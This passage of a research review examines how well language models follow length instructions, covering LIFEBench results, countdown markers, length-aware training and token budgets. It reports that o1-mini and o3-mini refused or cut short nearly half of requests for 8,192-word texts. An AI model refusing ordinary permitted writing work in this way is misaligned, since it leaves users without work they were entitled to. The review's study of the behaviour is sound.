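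Asking for a minimum length instead of an exact one changed o3-mini's answers as well as how they were scored. The model scored 16.7 when asked for exactly 8,192 words and 76.2 when asked for at least 8,192. The two formulas penalize short answers identically, so its answers must have fallen short less often or by less when it was given a minimum. It declined nearly half of the requests for exactly 8,192 words, mostly without attempting the text, so its low score on them is poor evidence of how much it could write.

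According to the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model that consistently met the 8,192-word minimum. But it scored 65.5, lower than o3-mini, and its answers fell short by 14% on average, counting those above the minimum as having no shortfall. The appendix's claim is based on average output lengths, where very long answers can offset short ones.

### Tasks, languages and long inputs

For exact targets, 19 of the 26 models had their lowest scores on summaries. They did especially badly when condensing a text of more than 10,000 words into a very short one. At long targets, models did better on summaries than on the other tasks, perhaps because the source gave them more material. The average for a task type therefore hides how its effect changes with target length. The main results also cannot separate the effect of task type from that of input length, because there are only 40 summarization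 tasks and their inputs are much longer than those of the other three types.

Zhang and colleagues tested input length separately. They cut 16 texts to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000 words, and asked models to continue each version at all ten target lengths. The scores of 21 of the 26 models fell markedly as the input grew. The largest drop was 13.6 points, for LongWriter-8B.

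According to the appendix, however, longer inputs helped models write more and follow long targets somewhat better. Both findings can be true if long inputs lower scores at short targets and raise them at long ones, as they do for summaries. Even so, no model reached a score of 50 with the longest inputs.

A supplementary test reduces the mismatch between tasks and targets by using 180 rewriting and translation tasks, each chosen so that the natural length of the answer is within 30% of the target. Scores still fell at long targets, which suggests that the mismatch was not the main reason for the decline. o3-mini scored above 60 at nearly every length, but no model did at 8,192 words, where the best, Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 53.

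#### English and Chinese

The paper's main text reports worse scores in Chinese for nearly all models, but its appendix concludes that neither language is consistently better. The clearer difference is that most models wrote more, relative to the target, in Chinese than in English. At a target of 128 words or characters, GPT-4o averaged 2% below the target in English and 34% above it in Chinese. At 8,192, o3-mini fell short by 80% in English and 47% in Chinese.

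The difference in units probably explains much of this. If a model has a typical amount to say about a subject, it will exceed a target in characters sooner than the same target in words, and it will come closer to a very high one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training data may also contribute. Testing either explanation would require targets that correspond to the same amount of content in both languages.

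### Vendors' stated maximums

Companies publish the maximum number of tokens their models can generate in one response. To find out whether models can use that capacity, Zhang and colleagues asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if the model's stated maximum was lower. They left out the summary tasks, which left 320 prompts, and manually removed outputs with repeated content. They then looked only at each model's longest answers, which favors the models.

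Seven of the 26 models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, met the target in the longest 10% of their answers. In the longest 25%, only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B without reasoning did so. These successes are less impressive because the Qwen models had a stated maximum of 8,192 tokens, which put their targets far below 32,768 words, and the Claude models' targets are unclear. Elsewhere in the appendix, the researchers exclude the Claude models from very long targets, saying their longer outputs were still experimental.

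A second test used fixed targets of 16,384 and 32,768 words. The table converts the average deviations for "at least" prompts into approximate lengths, in English words and Chinese characters combined.

| Model | Stated maximum in tokens | Output for at least 16,384 | Output for at least 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65,536 | 11,500 | 12,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning | 65,536 | 8,200 | 8,800 |
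| LongWriter-9B | Not listed | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not listed | 5,400 | 6,600 |
| o3-mini | 100,000 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
| o1-mini | 65,536 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 16,384 | 1,100 | Not tested |

Doubling the target hardly changed the output length for most of these models. o3-mini's output got shorter, although its stated maximum was the highest of all. GPT-4o stopped well short of its maximum. The comparison is less certain for reasoning models, because a vendor's maximum may include reasoning tokens, which would leave less room for the answer.

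Llama 3.1 8B's results also show a limitation of the Length Score. When asked for at least 32,768 words, it scored 12.6, the highest of any model, although its answers were shorter on average than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 8.8. A few of Llama's answers must have been extremely long. Zhang and colleagues found that very long outputs from this model and several others were often repetitive, so the higher score may partly come from repetition.

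Models could produce much more with a different method. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines for creative tasks with a target of exactly 8,192 words and had four models refine them before writing. The scores rose to between 66.6 and 76.4, from between 1.7 and 12.3:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With an outline | Average miss with an outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 76.4 | 9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 72.0 | 11% |
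| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 71.9 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 66.6 | 9% |

The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores for ordinary prompts cover all four task types. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also had output caps too low for 8,192 English words, so they may have written the texts in several responses, but the paper does not specify whether they did. The result is good evidence that planning helps produce a text of about the right length, but not that these models could write such a text in one response.

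### Results since spring 2025

Later researchers have mostly used LIFEBench to test methods of length control. In August 2025, Xie and Lee tested their countdown markers on its exact-length targets. In a separate test, they gave newer models a plain instruction to write a text on any topic at an exact length, with targets from 1 to 1,000 words. o4-mini missed the target by an average of 4% and matched it exactly in 41.6% of answers. GPT-4.1 missed by an average of 24% and matched it exactly in 1.9%.

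These figures are not a substitute for LIFEBench scores. In Xie and Lee's test, DeepSeek-V3 missed the target length by an average of 147%, compared with 12% to 23% at LIFEBench's targets from 32 to 1,024 words. Xie and Lee's targets go down to a single word, for which a ten-word answer is off by 900%, and their prompts leave the topic open. The choice of targets and tasks can therefore affect a score more than the choice between two models.

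Reported LIFEBench scores can also cover different target lengths. *LARFT* improved four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by an average of about 21 points across three length benchmarks, but it left out LIFEBench's two longest targets. Leaving those out would alone raise GPT-4o's original average score for exact targets from 49.1 to 60.7.

The models in the original results date from 2025 or earlier, so the sharp drop above 1,024 words may not apply to current ones. GPT-4o has difficulty writing more than about 1,000 words, but GPT-6 Astra wrote far longer briefs in *MA-Bench*. Those results don't show whether it can stop close to a target of 4,096 or 8,192 words.

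## Why errors run long at some targets and short at others

A common summary of these results is that models write too much when the target is short and too little when it is long. According to the default-length hypothesis, this happens because models drift towards the length they would have written without a target. Both the summary and the hypothesis fit LIFEBench's shortest and longest targets fairly well, but fit those in between badly. Experiments that give models a running word count, or train them to count, suggest that poor counting causes only some of the error.

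### What a default length would predict

A simple formula treats the output as a compromise between the target and the default:

output length = target^(1 − w) × default^w

Here w is how strongly the default pulls the output length, from 0 (the model follows the target exactly) to 1 (it ignores the target). Suppose the default is 500 words and w is 0.2. A request for 50 words then produces 79, which is 58% too many, and a request for 5,000 produces about 3,155, which is 37% too few. If the hypothesis is right in this form, a model's errors should switch from too long to too short only once, at its default length, and its percentage errors should grow as the target moves away from that length.

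One-sided limits cannot show whether a model runs long at some targets and short at others. A maximum catches only answers that are too long, so a benchmark like AlpacaEval-LI cannot detect answers that are too short. In LIFEBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 100 when asked for at most 64 words, 99.7 when asked for at least 64, and 22.3 when asked for exactly 64.

A very high maximum is still useful for estimating a model's default length, because it does little to constrain the answer. With a maximum of 16,384 words, GPT-4o averaged about 650 words in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 2,000. On exact targets, GPT-4o wrote too much at 512 words and slightly too little at 1,024, so its errors change direction near its default length, as the hypothesis predicts. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still wrote 27% too much at 4,096 words, about twice its apparent default, where the hypothesis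 predicts it would write too little. If the high maximum encouraged longer answers, its real default is even lower and the mismatch is worse.

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, models had to write critiques of 50 to 150 words, well below their usual length. The share of critiques within the range was 80.1% with one prompt and 63.3% with another. Critiques could have missed the range in either direction, but every miss was too long. The models could have drifted toward their usual length, or they could have treated 150 words as the target. Their usual length also depends on the form of the task. When the prompt asked for three critiques instead of one, each was much shorter, even without a request for brevity.

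*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists kinds of prompt edit that do and do not change a model's output. It finds that giving o4-mini a word count near its natural length often has no effect on the length. This is weak evidence of drift, since an answer already about the right length needs no change, but it confirms that targets near the default are poor tests of control.

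Any pull towards a default length also varies between models. *BeLLMan* (2025) had models summarize 100 research papers at targets from 100 to 1,000 words, ten times for each paper and target. Within a model family, larger models' median lengths were generally closer to the target.

### Models that undershoot short targets

The table gives average length deviations for English prompts that asked for an exact number of words in LIFEBench. None of the three models fits the simple summary.

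| Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8% | −30% | −31% | −12% | +16% | +25% | −3% | −17% | −50% | −78% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +6% | −12% | −15% | +1% | +20% | +27% | +1% | −28% | −39% | −77% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | −41% | −39% | −33% | −14% | −14% | −19% | −8% | −2% | −21% | −61% |

Doubao 1.5 Pro wrote too little at every target. Qwen2.5-7B wrote too little at the four shortest targets, too much at the next two, then too little again. No single default length can produce that pattern. Such errors were common among the 26 models. At least ten wrote too little on average at 64 words, and at least 17 wrote too much at 512 words.

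#### Deriving the direction from the score

When a paper reports only unsigned deviations, comparing a model's average deviation with its Length Score can reveal undershoot. Across both languages at 64 words, Qwen2.5-7B had an average deviation of 36% and a Length Score of 22.3.

If every miss had been an overshoot, each answer would have scored 100 × e^(−2d), where d is its deviation. This curve flattens as d grows, so a mix of small and large misses scores higher on average than equal misses with the same average deviation. For example, if one answer is on target and another is 72% too long, the average deviation is 36% and the average score is 61.8. If both are 36% too long, the average score is 48.7. By Jensen's inequality, this is the lowest possible average score for overshoots that average 36%.

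The actual score was less than half of that, so many answers must have been too short. This conclusion still holds if the constant is 3, which fits the worked examples in the LIFEBench appendix and gives a minimum score of 34.0. If every answer had been too short, the minimum would be 16.5, which is consistent with the actual score.

The argument holds only if the researchers removed the sign from each answer's deviation before averaging, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Otherwise, overshoots and undershoots could have cancelled out. Their separate table of signed deviations confirms that almost all of the error was undershoot, with averages of −31% in English, −39% in Chinese and −35% overall. Adding the signed and unsigned averages and halving the sum gives the contribution of overshoots, which is about half a percentage point out of 36.

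The same calculation shows that overshoots and undershoots can partly cancel in an average. At 2,048 words, Qwen2.5-7B's signed average was −23% and its unsigned average was 52%, so overshoots contributed about 14 or 15 points to the unsigned average and undershoots about 37 or 38. The paper's plots of average output length would show only a moderate shortfall. A few runaway answers can also distort such plots. For three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the average output fell as a short maximum rose, the opposite of what either the instruction or a fixed default would cause.

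All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Zhan and colleagues tested exact targets on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but only targets of 5 to 12 words, so their results cannot show whether the direction of error still changes at longer targets.

### Misjudging the length

A model will tend to write too much if it underestimates how much it has written, and to stop early if it overestimates. To look for such misjudgments, Zhang and colleagues gave models 60 LIFEBench tasks at seven targets from 128 to 8,192 words. They instructed the models to end each answer with its actual word count, not the requested one.

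Most models reported counts that were closer to the target than the real ones, tending to underestimate their length when they overshot and overestimate it when they undershot. GLM-4-9B reported roughly the requested number however much it had written. o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently underestimated their length, which fits their large overshoots at 1,024 words in the main test. The models with more accurate reports, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also had higher Length Scores.

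This is good evidence that models often lack an accurate count when they finish, but weaker evidence that a wrong count made them stop at the wrong place. GLM-4-9B may have copied the number from the prompt. A model could also invent a figure after finishing, without having used any estimate to decide when to stop. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results that can cross the target only once, so the curves could not show errors changing direction twice, as Qwen2.5-7B's did.

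A second experiment tested how well models count words as they write. Models had to insert a marker after every 100 words, with targets from 512 to 8,192 words. Most kept the intervals close to 100 words at the shorter targets but became less regular at the longer ones. Qwen2.5-7B's intervals ranged from 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning kept accurate intervals at every target, but this was not enough for them to reach long targets. In the main test, with a target of 8,192 English words, o3-mini fell 80% short and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell 27% short.

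Xie and Lee found that models counted much less accurately in very short texts. They showed 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked for the number of "tokens" in each. Average accuracy was at least 95% for one or two words and below 20% for ten. These results are hard to interpret because "tokens" is ambiguous, and a model that reasonably counted its own tokens or included punctuation would have been marked wrong.

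*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* provides more evidence of a link between estimating length and keeping to limits. In three small models, errors in estimating length grew with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B was better at counting words than tokens and also better at keeping to word limits. But this correlation could arise if some models are better at both tasks.

### Early endings and refusals

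Some answers are short because the model refused to write the full text. To find these answers, Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "a single response". They classed a matching answer of fewer than 100 words as a direct refusal and a longer one as a refusal with an attempt. In one example of the second kind, o1-mini wrote that 8,192 words was too long for one response and offered the beginning of a story.

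Such answers were negligible up to 1,024 words and remained below 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 they exceeded 10% on average and reached nearly 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini. The figures for longer answers may be too high, because a character in a story can also say "I'm sorry", and this is more likely in a longer story.

Refusals explain most of o3-mini's shortfall at the 8,192-word target. Its answers averaged 64% below the target, and if half of them were almost empty, those alone would put the average about 50% below. Refusals explain much less of the general shortfall across models. If 10% of a model's answers were empty and the rest were on target, its average would be only 10% too low, but 15 of the 26 models wrote less than half the requested length.

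Most models therefore stopped early without refusing the task. To study what makes models stop, Zhang and colleagues examined the probability that four open models gave to the token that ends an answer. As the target rose to 2,048 words, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B gave this token a lower probability and wrote more. At very long targets, the trend often reversed. The stated target seems to affect when models stop, but only up to a certain length.

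Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused o3-mini's refusals, but they also found refusals in base models. When asked for 8,192 words, four base models averaged between 567 and 1,090. Between 1.5% and 4% of their answers were direct refusals, and another 2% to 18% combined a refusal with an attempt. The researchers conclude that the problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of existing text.

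That conclusion is less certain than it sounds because a base model needs example exchanges in the prompt to behave like an assistant, and the length and style of those examples may have influenced the answers. Later training also matters a great deal, as Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed. Pretraining may leave a model unlikely to write long answers, and later training can strengthen or weaken that tendency.

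### Drafting and counting before the answer

Reasoning models can draft a text, count it and revise it before they answer. Zhang and colleagues print three examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Target | Words of reasoning | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 466 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 5,910 | 1,088 |
| 8,192 | 9,624 | 8,961 |

When the target was 16 words, the model numbered every word of several drafts, found that some had only 15, and added a word. At 1,024 words, it counted sentence by sentence and got 10, 15, 19, 19 and 12 words for the first five sentences, which actually have 9, 15, 20, 23 and 11. It then reported a total of exactly 1,024 and submitted an answer that was 6% too long. At 8,192 words, it divided the story into nine parts, set a word budget for each, and wrote a full draft.

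These examples show that the model can use such strategies, but not how well they usually work. Over the whole benchmark, it missed the 16-word target by a large margin on average, and its English answers for the 8,192-word target were too short on average.

The paper concludes that reasoning partly solves the problem for short targets but still fails for long ones. Scores at long targets do remain low, but the gains from reasoning aren't concentrated at short targets. The next table shows how many points reasoning added to two models' Length Scores for exact targets.

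| Model | 16 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.5 | +7.0 | +3.1 | +1.8 | +4.5 | +9.6 | +12.3 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.9 | +7.4 | +20.4 | −9.8 | −4.1 | +17.9 | +19.0 | +5.5 |

Neither model improved at 16 words, where counting is easiest, but both improved at the three longest targets. Planning may matter more than exact counting at those lengths, which would also explain why outlines raised LIFEBench scores so much at 8,192 words.

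### Countdown markers

A more direct test of the counting explanation is to supply the count and see whether the errors disappear. Xie and Lee did this in August 2025 with a prompt that makes the model write a number before each word. For a five-word answer, it writes 5 and a word, then 4 and a word, and so on down to 0, where it stops. A program removes the numbers before the words are counted. The model no longer has to track how much it has written, because each number shows how many words are left to write.

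The table shows results on MT-Bench-LI with exact targets, before and after adding the markers. o4-mini judged the quality of the answers.

| Model | Exact-match rate | Average miss in words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% → 74.9% | 9.9 → 2.7 | 4.84 → 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% → 63.4% | 11.0 → 1.6 | 5.24 → 5.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% → 73.7% | 14.9 → 7.6 | 5.73 → 5.03 |
| o4-mini | 46.9% → 80.6% | 2.8 → 28.5 | 4.63 → 4.69 |
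| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% → 32.0% | 16.8 → 54.1 | 4.61 → 4.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% → 40.6% | 23.0 → 463.6 | 3.65 → 3.98 |

The paper's abstract reports a larger gain for GPT-4.1, from under 30% to over 95% with quality preserved, but two of its tables show 74.9% and a clear fall in quality. GPT-4.1 did rise from 1.9% to 94.2% in the separate open-topic test. On MT-Bench-LI, some of the quality returned when GPT-4.1 wrote an ordinary draft first and then rewrote it with markers, which gave a score of 5.33 and an exact-match rate of 66.9%.

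For the last three models in the table, exact matches became more common but the average error grew. The markers must have made most answers more accurate and a few much less accurate. o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers, perhaps because the countdown looked like a request to reveal its reasoning.

Markers also had mixed results on LIFEBench. With them, GPT-4.1's average deviation fell from 22% to 6%, and its exact-match rate rose from 4.5% to 39.1%. But the average deviation across the seven models tested hardly changed, from 28.4% to 27.9%, because three of them got worse. According to Xie and Lee, 87% of the remaining failures were answers one word too short, in which the model had fused a marker with its word. An answer one word short of even a 16-word target deviates by only 6%, so the other failures must have been very large to keep the average so high.

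The experiment is strong evidence that most of GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's errors at the length of a chat reply came from the lack of a reliable count. Both models could write the right number of words once the count was visible. Counting may not fully explain the improvement, though, because the markers also discourage the model from stopping before it reaches 0. The results also don't explain why the original errors leaned in one direction. Poor counting alone would make some answers too long and others too short at every target, so a consistent lean needs a further cause, such as a biased estimate or a default length.

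### Training models to count

*LARFT* (March 2026) tests the same explanation by training. It combines two kinds of practice:

- **Length control.** The model writes four answers to a prompt with an exact target. Each earns a reward of 1 minus its unsigned length deviation, with a minimum of 0, and training makes the better answers in the group more likely.
- **Length recognition.** The model sees one of its own answers, has to state how many words it contains, and learns from the correct number. This part has the most weight at the start of training and fades to nothing by the end.

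The training set has 8,732 prompts with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The table gives the average unsigned deviation on LIFEBench's targets up to 2,048 words.

| Model | Original | Length control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

Length control alone reduced deviation by about 16 percentage points on average, and adding recognition reduced it by another 7. According to the paper, the combined method scored 4.6 points above the strongest alternative that used reinforcement learning across three length benchmarks.

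Recognition training by itself barely changed the Length Score, which went from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. But models that received recognition training followed by length control scored 3.9 points higher on average than those that received length control alone. Learning to count a finished text therefore doesn't make a model use that ability while writing, but it helps once training also rewards the right length.

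Poor counting contributes to the errors but is not their main cause, at least in these small models. Most of the improvement came from rewarding answers near the target, without separate training in counting. The models may have learned some counting indirectly from those rewards, so the two causes are not fully separate.

When the researchers trained the models to imitate answers of the requested length from the same data instead of using the reward, the average deviation rose for all four, to between 45% and 66%. This may be because imitation provides only good examples, so the model never learns that an otherwise similar answer of the wrong length is worse.

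The results do not show whether the training corrected answers that were too long or too short. In 26 of 28 cases, the paper's Length Score is exactly what LIFEBench's overshoot formula gives for the average deviation, so the score does not distinguish between the two. The training also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.5% to 74.5%, although the paper describes the largest loss on such general tests as about 2 points.

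*LARFT* also looked for signs of length in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. It used one linear model to predict an answer's length from the activity at its first token, and another to predict it from the activity at its last. Predictions from the first token became accurate only from about the tenth of the model's 28 layers, while those from the last token were already accurate in the second. *LARFT* interprets the first result as a plan for the answer's length and the second as a running count. But the prompt already states the target, and answers tend to be longer when the target is higher, so the first-token prediction may reflect the number in the prompt rather than a plan.

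## Limits stated in tokens or sentences

*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* compared the units on the same tasks and found that models usually missed token targets by more than word targets, even though models write in tokens. Token limits are also common as thinking budgets, which restrict how much a model reasons before it answers. Models often exceed these budgets.

### What a token limit asks for

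A word processor counts the words in a text but not the tokens. Users care about tokens mainly because they determine an answer's price and how long it takes. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, states in its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, that users pay for reasoning tokens as output even if they choose not to see them.

The number of tokens in a text also depends on the model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compares the tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) of ten model families. For most kinds of text, the amount of text per token differed by 20% to 50% between the tokenizers with the most and the least. The sentence "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" has 18 tokens in Llama 2, 15 in Llama 3 and 16 in Llama 4. It would therefore break a 16-token limit in Llama 2 but meet it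 in the two later versions.

A common rule of thumb is that a token is about 0.75 words. Roberts and colleagues found that the 10,000 most common English words average closer to 0.6 words per token for DeepSeek and Mistral models. For Claude and Gemini, the average is well above 0.75 for the 5,000 most common words. A user who uses this rule to convert a word limit into tokens may set a stricter or looser limit than intended.

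Very short token limits are hard to meet. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave when prompts and answers are compressed, used prompts that set a 15-token target for answers and capped the output at 20 tokens. Of 91,720 answers, 99.0% exceeded the target. They averaged 19.8 tokens, so nearly all hit the cap, and the result doesn't show how long they would have been without it.

### The same tasks with three units

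*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with exact targets ranging from 100 to 400 tokens, 100 to 400 words, or 5 to 30 sentences. (IFEval's sentence items set only minimums and maximums.) The models summarized 973 US government reports and wrote biographies of 183 people. The two larger models also answered 500 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations.

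The researchers then repeated the tests with live length feedback. Their software pauses the model after each sentence to insert the number of tokens, words or sentences written so far, and they explain this number in the prompt. The table shows the mean absolute error without and with this feedback.

| Task and model | Tokens | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, Qwen3-4B | 58 → 61 | 71 → 32 | 15.85 → 1.38 |
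| Reports, Qwen3-8B | 52 → 23 | 61 → 21 | 3.83 → 0.57 |
| Reports, Llama 3.1 8B | 109 → 34 | 33 → 16 | 2.94 → 0.25 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 80 → 93 | 28 → 19 | 10.94 → 0.28 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 79 → 23 | 55 → 9 | 2.67 → 0.05 |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 98 → 37 | 52 → 22 | 4.86 → 0.77 |
| ELI5, Qwen3-8B | 60 → 61 | 46 → 21 | 1.82 → 0.12 |
| ELI5, Llama 3.1 8B | 70 → 24 | 40 → 16 | 3.52 → 0.11 |

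Without feedback, the error was larger for tokens than for words in every row except the two for the Qwen models' summaries of reports (six of eight). The average target was 250 in both units, so the errors can be compared as shares of the target, although 250 tokens is less text than 250 words.

No unit was easiest for every model. Qwen3-8B's error on the reports was 3.83 sentences, or 22% of the average target of 17.5. Its errors in tokens and words were 21% and 24% of the average target. Llama 3.1 8B's errors varied much more between units, at 43% for tokens, 13% for words and 17% for sentences. Qwen3-4B missed its sentence targets on the reports by an average of 91%.

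The token errors may be large because models treat tokens as words. By the usual rule of thumb, a 250-word text has about 333 tokens, so a model that made this mistake would overshoot a 250-token target by about 83 tokens. Llama's errors are about that size, but they are unsigned, so we can't tell from them whether its answers were too long. Models may also have seen far more texts with a stated word count than with a stated token count.

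Longer targets make the task harder whatever the unit. *TASE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, found that accuracy fell sharply with length, both when models counted a text and when they wrote one to a set length. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on requests for fewer than 25 words but quickly got worse above that, and o3 was the exception to this decline. *TASE* gives some of its lengths in "words/tokens", so the unit isn't always clear, as with LongWeave's targets.

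#### What feedback changed

Feedback reduced the error by at least 84% for sentence targets and by 30% to 83% for word targets. It probably helps most with sentence targets because the model receives the count at the point where it must either stop or continue. With a word or token target, the model still has to estimate the length of its next sentence.

For tokens, the average error fell by more than half in five rows and rose slightly or moderately in the other three. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement on reports and biographies as consistent across models and units. In the three rows where the average error rose, the share of answers within ten tokens of the target also rose, in one case from 8% to 36%. Feedback must therefore have made many answers more accurate and others much less accurate. Adding one worked example of how to use the feedback mostly fixed this, reducing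 the three errors to 26, 14 and 10 tokens.

The feedback sometimes made answers worse. When Qwen3-8B answered ELI5 questions with token targets, its quality score from an LLM judge fell from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10. With the worked example, the score returned to 7.83. On the reports and biographies, quality mostly changed little.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on their own answers to 10,240 ELI5 questions. Many of these answers missed the requested length, so they changed the target in each prompt to within ten tokens or five words of the answer's length. After this training, Qwen3-8B missed token targets by an average of 24 without feedback and 16 with it, and its quality scores rose slightly. But training without feedback increased the error on sentence targets from 1.82 to 2.21.

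These results suggest that poor counting causes much of the error, at least in models of this size. But they measure performance with an external counter, and a user who only types a limit into a chat window gets the larger errors.

### LIFEBench-token

LIFEBench-token, the adapted benchmark from *Length Value Model*, tests newer and larger models. Its prompts state the target in tokens, as in "Your answer must be equal to 512 tokens."

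*Length Value Model* gives a target range of 32 to 1,024 tokens in its main text, but its appendix lists all ten original targets, from 16 to 8,192. The scores fit the narrower range. GPT-4o scored 98.5 on minimums, which would be almost impossible if the average included minimums of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, since GPT-4o rarely writes that much.

The table gives the scores from ordinary prompts. The last column is the average unsigned deviation for exact targets.

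| Model | Exactly | At most | At least | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 51.3 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 124% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 | 131% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3 | 57.3 | 99.6 | 123% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 | 135% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.8 | 87.0 | 99.3 | 90% |
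| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 | 71% |

Most of these models evidently wrote too much. They almost always reached the minimums but often exceeded the maximums, and an average deviation above 100% requires large overshoots. Only Qwen2.5-7B did better on maximums than on minimums. If the models treated tokens as words, that would explain only part of the overshoot. An English answer would then be about 33% too long and score about 51, but most of the scores for exact targets are lower.

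Reasoning raised the exact-target scores of GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models by 10 to 18 points. It also increased the Claude models' average deviation, so more of their answers were close to the target, but some were even longer.

GPT-4o averages 49.1 for exact targets in the original LIFEBench and 35.5 here, but comparing the two would be misleading because the original average includes very long targets and counts the length of Chinese answers in characters.

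#### Feedback compared with other methods

*Length Value Model* also compared live feedback with other ways of reaching an exact token target. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.9. The next table gives its scores when each method could call the model two, four or eight times.

| Method | Two calls | Four calls | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of several separate answers | 38.4 | 47.2 | 58.1 |
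| Live length feedback | 30.4 | 46.5 | 66.6 |
| Revise the complete answer | 60.6 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Revise it with a length value model | 73.8 | 80.5 | 83.6 |

With two calls, the model sees its token count only once before it finishes, which didn't help. Gu and colleagues' method of revising a complete answer worked better at every number of calls. Xie and Lee's countdown markers scored only 28.8 when adapted to tokens. A marker before each word doesn't count tokens directly, since a word may have several, but a small model may also have had trouble with the format.

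The length value model in the last row is a second, smaller model that estimates how much text remains after each token. It expresses this as a value between −1 and 0:

value = −(1 − γ^r)

Here r is the number of tokens remaining and γ is 0.997 for this model. The value is −0.95 with 1,000 tokens to go and −0.26 with 100 to go. At each step, the software considers the main model's 15 most likely next tokens and picks the one whose estimated value best fits the number of tokens left before the target. Used alone in a single pass, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 30.9 to 64.8. As with GLoBo, the gain comes from software that steers the length. In a separate speed test, the method made generation take 1.9 times as long, even when the software skipped the steps where the main model was already confident.

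### Thinking budgets stated in the prompt

Reasoning models may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before their answer, so users may want to limit the reasoning separately. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Requested tokens | Qwen3-8B used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Accuracy |
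|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 (+69%) | 92.0% | 397 (+55%) | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 (+30%) | 90.0% | 479 (−6%) | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 (−28%) | 89.3% | 565 (−45%) | 96.7% |

Both models exceeded the smallest token budget and did not use all of the largest. This shows drift towards a default length much more clearly than the LIFEBench results, in which some models' errors changed direction more than once. A mathematics problem also gives the model a natural place to stop once it has found the answer. Accuracy barely changed with the budget, so the extra reasoning at higher budgets was apparently unnecessary.

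The requests still had some effect. Quadrupling the budget lengthened the reasoning by 70% for Qwen3-8B and by 42% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Fitting the default-length hypothesis's formula to the larger model's results at the smallest and largest budgets gives a default of about 460 tokens and a pull (w) of about 0.75. The formula then predicts 474 tokens for the middle budget, close to the actual 479. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, predicting 564 tokens where the model used 667.

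At the largest budget, a model that used 735 tokens when told to stay under 1,024 followed the instruction, although Verma describes the result as an undershoot. Qwen3-8B failed mainly at tight budgets, exceeding the limit on 82.5% of problems with a 256-token limit and on 15.7% with a 1,024-token limit.

The experiment covers only two models from one family and one easy dataset. Accuracy was already around 90% or higher, which left little room for more reasoning to improve it. The experiment also included no run without a budget, so the default length is inferred from the three budgets.

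### Ceilings that never reach the prompt

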